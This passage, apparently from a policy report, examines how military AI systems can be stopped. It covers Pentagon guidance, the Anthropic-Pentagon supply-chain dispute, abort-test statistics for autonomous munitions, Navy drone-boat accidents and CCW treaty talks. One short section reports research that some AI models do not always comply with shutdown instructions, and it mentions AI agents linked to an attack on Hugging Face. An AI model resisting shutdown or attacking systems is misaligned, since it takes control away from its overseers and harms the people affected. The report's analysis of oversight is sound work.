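It is less clear who may order a rollback. The Department of Defense's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire* asks who has root access (full administrative control of a system), who is responsible for monitoring after deployment, and what the process is when someone discovers a type of error. The answers would identify who could stop Sorrel and who should respond to a fault, but these people may not have the authority to stop it. The administrator with root access may be afraid to leave six headquarters without a targeting program, and the general who could give that order may be asleep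 and unfamiliar with Sorrel. The questionnaire would be more useful if it asked for the name of one person on each shift who may order a stop without consulting anyone else.

### Whether the guidance survived January 2026

In a January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to adopt AI faster and to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. No public document shows that the department withdrew the toolkit or the guidelines as a result. The GAO's October report treats the plan behind the toolkit as current policy, which is the best evidence that the toolkit is still in effect, at least on paper.

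There is little evidence that new projects use the toolkit. The Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* instructs staff to use the guide and the toolkit together, but it predates the memorandum. A programme manager can still work through the toolkit's questions, though nothing public suggests that a new project would face consequences for skipping them.

### A supplier must not be able to switch it off

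Sorrel's maker might discover the fault before the headquarters does, for example from another customer's complaint. Under NSPM-11, the maker should not be able to shut Sorrel down on its own initiative. The memorandum orders agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which American forces depend, or "materially modify" one without the federal government's knowledge and approval.

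The purpose is to keep AI available in a war. The White House wants a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict". A company might withdraw its service because its managers object to an operation, and an enemy who had broken into the company's network could cut the service off at a more damaging moment. The rule on modifications also addresses the more ordinary danger of an update like the one that broke Sorrel. If the government has to approve each material change, it at least knows when the program changed and can ask to keep the old version.

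The memorandum leaves unclear whether the government may let a supplier keep the ability to switch off its system. Its wording on approval directly follows "materially modify" and may apply only to that. On this strict reading, a supplier must not be able to disable the system at all, even with permission. The White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval", so the exception covers all three. This looser reading is easier to put into practice. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that private firms own and operate these systems, and a firm that runs a model on its own computers can always turn them off. A contract can forbid this, but the firm would still be able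 to do it. Only moving the model to government computers would come close to removing that ability.

On either reading, the government keeps control of the safety stop. The rule does not prevent a commander or military administrator from switching off Sorrel, and the same paragraph requires AI to be controllable. But the rule takes a stop away from suppliers without requiring the armed forces to build one. The memorandum defines "AI incident response", which covers detecting and recovering from malfunctions, but none of its public provisions uses the term, though the classified annex may.

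The rule has a weakness if the department still relies on companies to monitor their own products, because the people most likely to notice a fault are not allowed to stop the software themselves. A contract could deal with this by naming a duty officer whom the supplier can reach at any hour and who can order an immediate stop. On the looser reading of the rule, the government could also approve certain emergency stops in advance.

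Companies have good reason to comply, because agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with those that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year where they need the supplier for national security, but must report each one in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The exceptions suggest that the White House expects some agencies to depend too heavily on a supplier to drop it quickly. That dependence is a larger version of the problem of having no manual fallback.

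### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The question of supplier control had reached the courts three months before the memorandum. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account of the dispute. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, and in September 2025 insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

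The Pentagon maintained that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors may not dictate operational uses. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports the reply of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He accepts that the military makes operational decisions, and says the two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas". He also argues that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

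On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Formal notices followed on 4 March under two laws. Anthropic challenged them in two courts, which reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims on 27 August, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Lin found that the government had punished the company for protected speech and had given it no chance to respond, and that the department's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works". The government had argued that Anthropic could keep backdoor access to its models after delivery. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports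 that Lin found the company had no such access to models deployed in national security systems. She added that the department was "undisputedly free" to choose another supplier.

In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon had "ample support". The judges wrote that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude that prevent it from doing certain tasks. They thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered necessary and covered by the contract. They had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that this law depends on what a company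 does rather than why.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. No decision had become public by early December 2026. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The appeals ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

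### A limit on use is not an off switch

The dispute involves three powers that a supplier might have, and they affect a military user very differently.

A supplier can forbid a use by contract, but the contract alone does not stop a system from working. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms and then broken them, Anthropic could have gone to court, but the system would have kept running in the meantime unless someone intervened. A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain tasks. To an officer during an operation, an unexpected refusal is much like a partial shutdown, even though nobody has switched anything off. A supplier with remote access can also cut off or change a system that is already running.

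The contract talks were about the first power, the appeals court's reasoning relies mainly on the second, and Lin's finding on backdoor access concerns the last. The two courts disagreed about how serious the risk was, but their factual points are compatible, because a company with no access to a deployed model can still decide how the next version will behave. The practical protection is to test each version before installing it and to keep the old one. Lin wrote that Anthropic's technology is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, which is a reason to apply the same checks to every supplier.

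None of the three powers gives an operator a way to stop a misbehaving system. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons might have kept Claude out of systems that attack without a person's approval, and so reduced how often someone would need to intervene. If the Pentagon builds such a system, with Claude or another model, it still has to provide the stop mechanism itself.

### When the software acts on its own

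Sorrel only makes recommendations, whereas an AI agent uses other software to carry out a task in many steps. In June 2026 the Pentagon said it was linking such agents into a network for commanders.

Suppose a commander instructs an agent to organise a supply convoy. It reserves 30 lorries, orders fuel and hands the route to a second agent, which instructs a third to arrange an escort. An officer then sees that the convoy is going to the wrong town and stops the first agent. The lorries stay reserved and the fuel is still on its way. The other two agents keep working because they have received no signal that the order behind their tasks no longer applies.

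One remedy is to attach the original order's number to every task that follows from it, so that cancelling the order cancels the tasks. But some steps cannot be undone, such as sending a message that someone has already read, and others are dangerous to leave half finished. If an agent moving a list of minefields between databases is stopped after deleting the old copy but before writing the new one, the list is lost. Designers therefore have to choose points at which an agent can safely stop, and limit what it does between them.

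Research published in 2026 shows that some AI models do not always comply with instructions to shut down. A method for stopping an agent should therefore work even if the agent does not comply. An administrator can withdraw the accounts and permissions the agent uses, or shut down the computers it runs on. In a network, those accounts may belong to several organisations, each of which would have to act.

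Switching off an agent also requires knowing whose it is. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, about a week after the attack ended. A military network could have agents from several services and suppliers working on the same task, so it needs a record of which agent took each action and who can stop that agent. If an agent sends a convoy towards the wrong town, an officer has to find that person before the convoy arrives.

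## Testing whether the stop works

An army can test whether an officer could stop a runaway convoy agent in time by staging the fault in an exercise, but the result is clear only if someone has first decided what counts as success. The American governability principle calls only for "the ability to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system, and a munition whose abort button works once in ten tries arguably has that ability.

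### A requirement that a munition can fail

A testable requirement names the fault, the conditions, who acts, the time allowed, the safe state and the success rate. Here is one for the hypothetical munition that dives from 700 metres at 70 metres a second, with invented figures:

> During a dive, 8 seconds before impact, a test fault makes the software switch from the vehicle the operator selected to a different one. A trained operator who is supervising two munitions and doesn't know the fault is coming must stop the attack with the standard controls. The munition must have pulled out of its dive within 7 seconds of the switch. Within two minutes it must reach an empty area the operator chose before launch and make its warhead safe. This must succeed in at least 95% of cases, shown with 95% confidence, in each of three conditions: by day, at night, and with a jammer of a stated power beside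 the target.

| | Example requirement | Governability principle |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The software switches to another vehicle | "Unintended behavior", without a definition |
| Conditions | Day, night and jamming, with two munitions per operator | None beyond "deployed" |
| Who acts | A trained operator who has had no warning | Not specified |
| Time allowed | 7 seconds | None |
| Safe state | Over an empty area with a safe warhead | "Disengage or deactivate" |
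| Success rate | 95%, with 95% confidence | None |

The munition would probably fail the test. The stop signal takes half a second to arrive and the munition needs 2 seconds to pull out of its dive, which leaves the operator 4.5 seconds to notice that the software has switched vehicles, decide and press the button. The operator in the earlier example took 8 seconds. The maker could add an alarm that sounds when the software switches to a different vehicle, or start the dive from higher up.

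Jamming is a harder problem because it can block the stop command. Unless the maker programs the munition to break off its attack whenever it loses the link, the buyer has to reject it or accept in writing that nobody can stop it near a jammer. The officials who conduct the senior review would then at least know about this limit before approving the munition.

The requirement still has two gaps. A munition that aborted every attack would pass, so the buyer should also set a minimum share of sound attacks it must complete. The requirement also covers only faults, so the buyer should set a separate one, with the same deadline, for cases such as a bus pulling up beside the target.

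The right numbers vary by weapon, so they belong in each weapon's contract and test plan rather than in the principle. But the principle could require every programme to fill in the six rows.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a stop fails 1% of the time, the chance of *n* successes in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which falls just below 5% at 299 trials. A tester who sees no failures in 299 independent trials can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. The confidence level means that a munition whose stop fails 1% of the time or more would pass such a test less than one time in 20.

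| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The example requirement calls for 59 stops without a failure in each of its three conditions, or 177 in total. At ten trials a day, that takes 18 days, while showing a failure rate below 0.1% in just one condition would take 300 days.

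The tester also has to set the number of trials beforehand. A team that keeps flying more trials after each failure until the results look acceptable will eventually pass a munition that should have failed.

The calculation assumes independent trials, and repeated flights by the same few drones are not independent. If 1 drone in 20 leaves the factory with a faulty radio receiver, a sample of ten has a 60% chance of containing no faulty drones. The team could fly those ten 299 times without a failure and still know very little about the receivers in the rest of the stock.

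### What a calm test range leaves out

Test results apply only to conditions like those of the test. Suppose a munition's stop fails on 0.1% of flights without jamming and on 30% of flights with it. On a range without a jammer, the stop has about a 74% chance of working in all of 299 trials. In a war where the enemy jams half of all flights, it would fail about 15% of the time. Another 3,000 trials on the same range would improve the estimate only for unjammed flights.

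Operators are difficult to surprise in a test. An operator who has come to the range to test an abort button is waiting to press it, unlike a Patriot crew after hours without incident. Testers could hide 20 faults among 400 ordinary flights and keep the schedule secret. But a crew that has seen three faults in a week will watch more closely than a crew in the field, so the testers would need many crews and would get only a few useful trials from each.

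Simulators can run thousands of trials cheaply and let testers stage a strike on a crowded street without endangering anyone. But a simulated jammer does only what its programmers thought of, so testers also need some live trials against people who are free to invent their own interference, partly to check the simulator.

A software update can invalidate all of this evidence, because the trials tested a different version. An update to target recognition might slow the onboard computer by half a second, a significant delay when the operator has only 4.5 seconds. It might also change the kinds of mistakes the munition makes, so that operators no longer recognise them. If the maker issues an update every month and a full series of trials takes 300 days, the software tested will always have been replaced by the time the trials end.

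Engineers can keep some test results valid after an update by separating the stop software from the AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends this separation, which it calls code isolation. If an update leaves the abort software and its computer untouched, the old trials may still show how fast the munition reacts to a command, but they no longer show how well operators notice its mistakes.

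### Why testing the switch alone misleads

The simplest test is to press the abort button and see whether the munition reacts. This tests only the end of the five-step sequence from noticing a fault to reaching a safe state. The table shows how many of 1,000 faults make it through each step, with the decision and the command combined in one row. The percentages are illustrative, and each applies only to faults for which the previous step succeeded.

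| Step | Success rate | Stops still possible | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the fault | 95% | 950 | 50 |
| The decision comes in time | 90% | 855 | 95 |
| The command arrives | 80% | 684 | 171 |
| The system responds | 99% | 677 | 7 |

The stop works in 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.99 of cases, or about 68%. A test of the switch alone would show a 99% success rate. The switch causes only seven of the 323 failures in every 1,000 cases, so a perfect switch would raise the overall rate by less than one percentage point. If 95% of commands arrived instead of 80%, the overall rate would rise to about 80%.

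If separate teams test each step, their combined results can give the wrong overall success rate, even when every test is careful. Suppose the radio team finds that 80% of commands arrive across all flights. The jamming that cuts the link may also disrupt the munition's navigation, so faults could be most common on the flights where commands are least likely to arrive. If only 40% of commands arrive on flights with a fault, the stop works about 34% of the time.

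The safer method is to stage a fault, leave the crew alone and record whether the munition reaches its safe state in time. Tests of single steps are still useful for finding where failures come from.

### What US test guidance asks for

The Pentagon tests weapons in two overlapping stages. Developmental testing looks for faults while engineers can still change the design. Operational testing then checks whether ordinary users can do their job with the finished system in realistic conditions.

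The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets binding procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must evaluate whether a system is governable, how quickly it responds to its users, and whether users can predict its actions, including when it leaves its expected limits. Most usefully, they must also assess users' ability to "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors", which means testing the users as well as the mechanism for stopping the system.

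The manual sets no pass mark for any of these, so a tester who found that a stop worked 68% of the time would have no figure to judge it by. The glossary defines "governable" by repeating the 2020 principle. For specifics, the manual refers testers to the Responsible AI Toolkit, but the Toolkit's published question about stopping needs only a yes or no. Each programme therefore has to set its own pass mark, and a manager whose drone is already late and expensive has little reason to set a demanding one.

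The department deals better with updates. Programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after a system enters service, and test plans must track data and model versions. Testers must support ways of monitoring systems in service, such as automatic alerts, or disengagement and a return to an earlier version or safer mode. They must also withhold some test data from developers, who could otherwise tune the software to pass.

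The manual excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and generative AI until test methods for them mature. It therefore has no procedure for an agent run by a language model, such as one that might organise a supply convoy.

The department offers guidebooks instead of orders for developmental testing. Officials admit in the guidebook on autonomous systems that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often "untestable, or poorly defined", and that nobody knows how AI components will perform in untested scenarios. They add that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. The guidebook does not cover decision aids that take no physical action, so it would not help test Sorrel, the imaginary targeting program. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems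 Guidebook* (2025) is more likely to help.

The American guidance is still more directly useful than NATO's planned process certificate.

### The cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks that programmes on the office's oversight list follow the manual. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in combat, and the director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. A programme on the list needs the director's approval to depart from the manual's procedures.

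On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that it previously had 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. At the time, a defence official gave DefenseScoop a lower civilian count of 82, plus 12 military personnel. Hegseth also ended most of the office's contractor support, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) estimates at 100 to 200 people.

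Hegseth's reason was that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to the troops. He expected to save $300 million a year. The concern about speed is reasonable, because testing takes time and a soldier who needs a drone now isn't helped by a thorough report on it in two years.

A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reported that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Staff who assess individual weapons told the auditors that they had been given more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. They believe the cuts increase the risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Having just seen most of their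 colleagues leave, they are not neutral, but they are well placed to judge that risk.

The oversight list held 265 programmes before the reorganisation. The GAO mentions several factors behind the reduction, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it. For new drones, the more serious gap may be in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast way to buy weapons that skips some of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the list in February 2026. If the Army bought Thistle this way, it would still have to follow the test manual, but the independent office would probably not check that it did.

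In a letter of 12 August 2026, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of Congress complained that the department had still not supplied any analysis justifying the cuts. They noted that Congress had since required the department to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, argues in Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) that defunding the office would cost more than it saves. In his June letter on the weapons directive, Gallego asked what would reduce the risks if updating the directive compressed testing.

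No public evidence links the cuts to a failed or omitted test of a stop control. But tests under surprise and jamming are slow, expensive and likely to embarrass a programme, so they are the most likely to be dropped if nobody independent insists on them.

### Drone boats that misbehaved in trials

Uncrewed craft went wrong in three US Navy trials in 2025, even in controlled conditions. None of the accounts mentions an attack or an armed boat. The main source for two of the trials is an August 2025 Reuters investigation, which Dawn republished as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025).

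On 23 June a support boat was towing a drone boat made by BlackSea Technologies out of a harbour in California when the drone boat suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention, and the Navy ended the test early, as DefenseScoop first reported. The drone boat had reportedly received an "inadvertent command", according to *Incident 1561* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures.

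According to an account quoted in Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled*, the crews had put the drone boats' engines in neutral and turned off their autonomy mode for the tow. If so, the boat looked deactivated, but a stray command could still start it moving. Testing only whether the boat stopped on command would not have revealed this. The testers would also have had to switch the boat off, send it commands it should ignore and see whether it stayed still.

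In July, during another test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, BlackSea and Saronic. Stopping did not make the first boat safe, because it lay in the path of other craft. A requirement for such boats would also have to cover the boats around them, for example by giving each a few seconds to steer clear when another stops.

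One anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. The public accounts do not establish whether anyone had a working stop command in either case, or tried to use one. The June accident may have been too sudden for any command to help. In July the officials already knew that one boat had stalled, so someone might have had time to halt the other.

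Idle boats had also caused trouble in May. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a blog post that relays a newspaper's account, describes an attempt to launch 30 drone boats running Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which left them adrift as a hazard to other vessels. Personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Idling kept the boats from running on when nobody could command them. It would have been a good safe state for one boat on an empty sea, but it worked badly for 30 boats in the middle of an exercise.

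After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The company says it stands behind the safety of its product. The Navy office that buys the boats came under review because of a series of setbacks. According to Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, Hegseth has since ordered a new manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to top leadership. Nothing public links that decision to the accidents, and the Navy has not announced any change to how its drone boats stop.

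### What the public cannot see

The Navy has not published its findings on any of the three trials. The Pentagon has also published no success rate for stopping any autonomous weapon, with or without jamming. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because an enemy could use the figures.

On 30 July 2026 the department's test office also restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports on major weapons, which can now be read only with a military access card. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) gives the official reason, that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who co-led the August letter, replied that hiding reports on malfunctions could lead to service members' deaths.

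The department's concern is plausible for future reports, but removing old ones achieves little because any adversary who wanted them has had years to download them. POGO (2026), a watchdog group, has put copies of the annual reports and oversight lists online, but it cannot do the same for reports the department never releases.

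## Attempts to make intervention an international rule

Governments can promise each other that people can stop their weapons, even if they keep their test results secret. States have argued for more than ten years about turning such promises into law. They meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule, as Khaama Press points out.

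For 2024 to 2026, the parties told a group of government experts to agree on "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a series of unofficial automatic transcripts, a Pakistani delegate recalls the last night of the 2023 session. According to the delegate, delegations were still asking one another late that night whether they could accept the text, and they ended up deleting almost all of it.

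### The draft of December 2025

The experts worked from a draft that their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. In the version of 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), the wording gets weaker as the text moves towards deactivation. Using an autonomous weapon is "prohibited" if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of armed conflict requires. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the weapon's use and effects lawful. However, the draft uses only "should" when it lists the measures by which states would ensure this control.

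Those measures include limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. States should also restrict the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". Under the stop clause, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapons "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapons have a built-in mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

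The "and/or" in the draft lets a state field a munition that nobody can call back, provided the fuze deactivates at the end of the flight. The ICRC's 2025 position paper accepts self-deactivation as a substitute only where human intervention is not feasible, a condition the draft leaves out.

Another sentence partly made up for the weak verb. It said the measures "must be taken into account in the design, development, and use" of autonomous weapons. A state would therefore have had to consider an off switch at the design stage, even if it decided against one. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers objected because legal reviews, testing and training appeared only as recommendations.

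### What the ICRC wanted to keep and add

The chair circulated a new draft in July 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft's paragraph on human control covered a responsible chain of command, operational limits, an assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission, and the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

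The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) asked states to keep that paragraph in full detail, along with the definition of autonomous weapons, the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and the requirements for realistic testing and predictable behaviour. The ICRC proposed no substantive change to the clause on deactivation, although its own position is more demanding. It seems to have judged the imperfect clause worth defending while some states were trying to weaken it.

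The ICRC wanted two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons would not seriously risk breaking the law, for example by attacking wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because the military use of other objects can end before the strike. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to carrying civilians.

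The ban would remove some cases in which nobody could intervene in time. A soldier can drop his rifle and raise his hands in two seconds, less time than the operator in the earlier diving-munition example needed just to notice a child. The ICRC would apply the deactivation clause to the remaining weapons.

### The argument over the stop clause

On about 1 September, the experts spent an afternoon on the paragraphs about human control, and the United Nations transcript records most of the arguments on each side. Ireland had proposed that people must "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which it said contradicts autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which a person cannot abort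 the attack.

Norway replied that nobody was asking for constant control. The duty of constant care in Article 57 requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Norway argued that if the law requires a new judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment. Pakistan made the same point by distinguishing care from capacity. If the rule requires only care, a commander who acts diligently has complied, whatever the weapon can do. This distinction is useful because existing law already requires care.

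By then the stop clause said that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated or neutralized in a timely manner", as the United Arab Emirates quoted it. The United States objected to "timely" because the law of armed conflict sets no abstract time limits on weapons. It proposed measures "to the extent feasible" to neutralise or deactivate a weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose. This wording came from the CCW's rules on mines.

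That would make the clause a way of cleaning up afterwards rather than preventing a wrong strike, because the software of a munition diving at a truck full of refugees would still classify it as serving its military purpose. But the United States also proposed a second clause, on measures to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement" or otherwise intervene, again to the extent feasible. This clause goes further than the Pentagon's own directive in one respect, since it would cover every autonomous weapon and would not depend on a malfunction.

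China wanted developers to build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed", and pointed out that some small weapons already switch themselves off when they lose contact.

The wording matters for a weapon like Thistle, the hypothetical American drone that spends most of its mission beyond radio range. The Army could give it a fuze that stops working when its 90 minutes are up.

| Proposed wording | Would Thistle comply? |
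|---|---|
| December draft: timely deactivation "and/or" a built-in mechanism | Yes, because of the fuze |
| China: deactivation and self-destruction "as needed" | Yes, if its government decides that the fuze is enough |
| United States, on deactivation: once the weapon no longer serves its purpose, as far as feasible | Yes, because of the fuze |
| United States, on intervention: redirect, suspend or cancel, as far as feasible | Yes, if a longer-range radio was not feasible |
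| Ireland, with Norway's changes: people keep the capacity to act on a new judgement | No, while it is out of contact |

Delegations also disagreed about whether the list of measures was compulsory. Israel called them practical tools for use "where appropriate", Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, and Australia could not accept wording that required them in all circumstances. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" turned essential safeguards into options. The ICRC replied that the measures were already a minimum. The deactivation clause required only that a user be able to deactivate the weapon and let the user decide when.

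### What the experts adopted

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he had removed a paragraph under which states "shall" refrain from making or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken existing obligations. The next day he stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for finishing after a deadline, and the group adopted its report by consensus, with 4 September as the official date.

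According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The experts cut these references after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Elements adopted in September 2026 |
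|---|---|---|
| Weapons that people cannot use lawfully | Use "prohibited" | Restrictions kept |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" | "Control and human judgment" needed, exercised "directly or indirectly" |
| Limits on operation | States "should ensure" limits on targets, time, area and engagements | Measures for exercising control; restriction to military objects gone since July |
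| Stopping the weapon | States "should ensure" timely deactivation "and/or" a built-in mechanism | Apparently kept as a measure |
| Design and development | States "must" take the measures into account | References removed |

The evidence that the stop clause survived is indirect. At a meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France listed subjects missing from the report, including limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters. Neither France nor Human Rights Watch listed deactivation as missing. But Panama regretted the loss of some measures on applying human control in practice, without naming them. None of these accounts quotes the final clause, so it is unclear whether it says "timely" or "to the extent feasible". It probably does not say "must", because the paragraph on measures for control was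 not among those that Türkiye named on the last day as using the word. Türkiye said, however, that its list was incomplete.

The cut to the text on design and development may matter more than either phrase to whether a weapon can be stopped. A commander can shorten a mission or choose an empty area on the day of an attack, but nobody can add a radio receiver to a drone in flight. If a rule covers only use, a state can argue that it used the drone as carefully as its design allowed.

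The elements also leave out some weapons that are hard to stop. In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair says the definition covers a weapon that chooses among a category of targets, but not one that attacks a specific group of targets people have already identified. The Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction. The definition would therefore cover Thistle, but probably not a Ukrainian drone that loses its link after its pilot has marked a truck.

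### Why states disagree about a treaty

Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

Their reasons are partly humanitarian and partly practical. Three campaign groups warned in a joint statement before the Review Conference, published by Human Rights Watch (2026), that autonomous weapons could become entrenched in military practice before any law restricts them. Austria wants to avoid a "myriad" of national interpretations. Belgium told the experts in March that its commanders need a clear framework because they will be held accountable when something goes wrong, and that arms makers want guidance to reduce their legal risk. Knowing beforehand what kind of deactivation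 mechanism the law requires would help an army that has to explain a wrong strike.

Russia sees no convincing case for additional restrictions. It told the September meeting that existing law applies fully, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and that human control is important but each state should choose its form. Israel also considers existing law sufficient. It objects to "human judgment and control" as a single concept because readers may take it to mean continuous supervision, when people can also exercise judgment in designing a weapon and planning a mission.

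The United States has made a similar argument. It said that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" is a new term that the law does not require, and that states interpret such phrases differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It preferred to spell out existing rules and specific measures. This preference has some merit, because a precise clause on cancelling an attack would be more useful to an engineer than a broad phrase about control. But the United States also wanted the specific clauses on stopping a weapon to apply only as far as feasible.

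Türkiye joined the consensus but attached several conditions, which it read into the record on 4 September. It said that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, also said that "must" in the text reflects only obligations each state already has. It opposes using the elements as a step towards a binding treaty.

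Few states disagree with Türkiye about constant control. Norway, Bulgaria and the ICRC said the law does not require it. Sri Lanka came closest to demanding it, arguing that timely deactivation needs real-time control and that "indirect" control is a loophole. An operator can call off a drone without steering it continuously, and states mainly disagree about whether people must be able to step in like this when circumstances change.

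### The Review Conference and the UN vote

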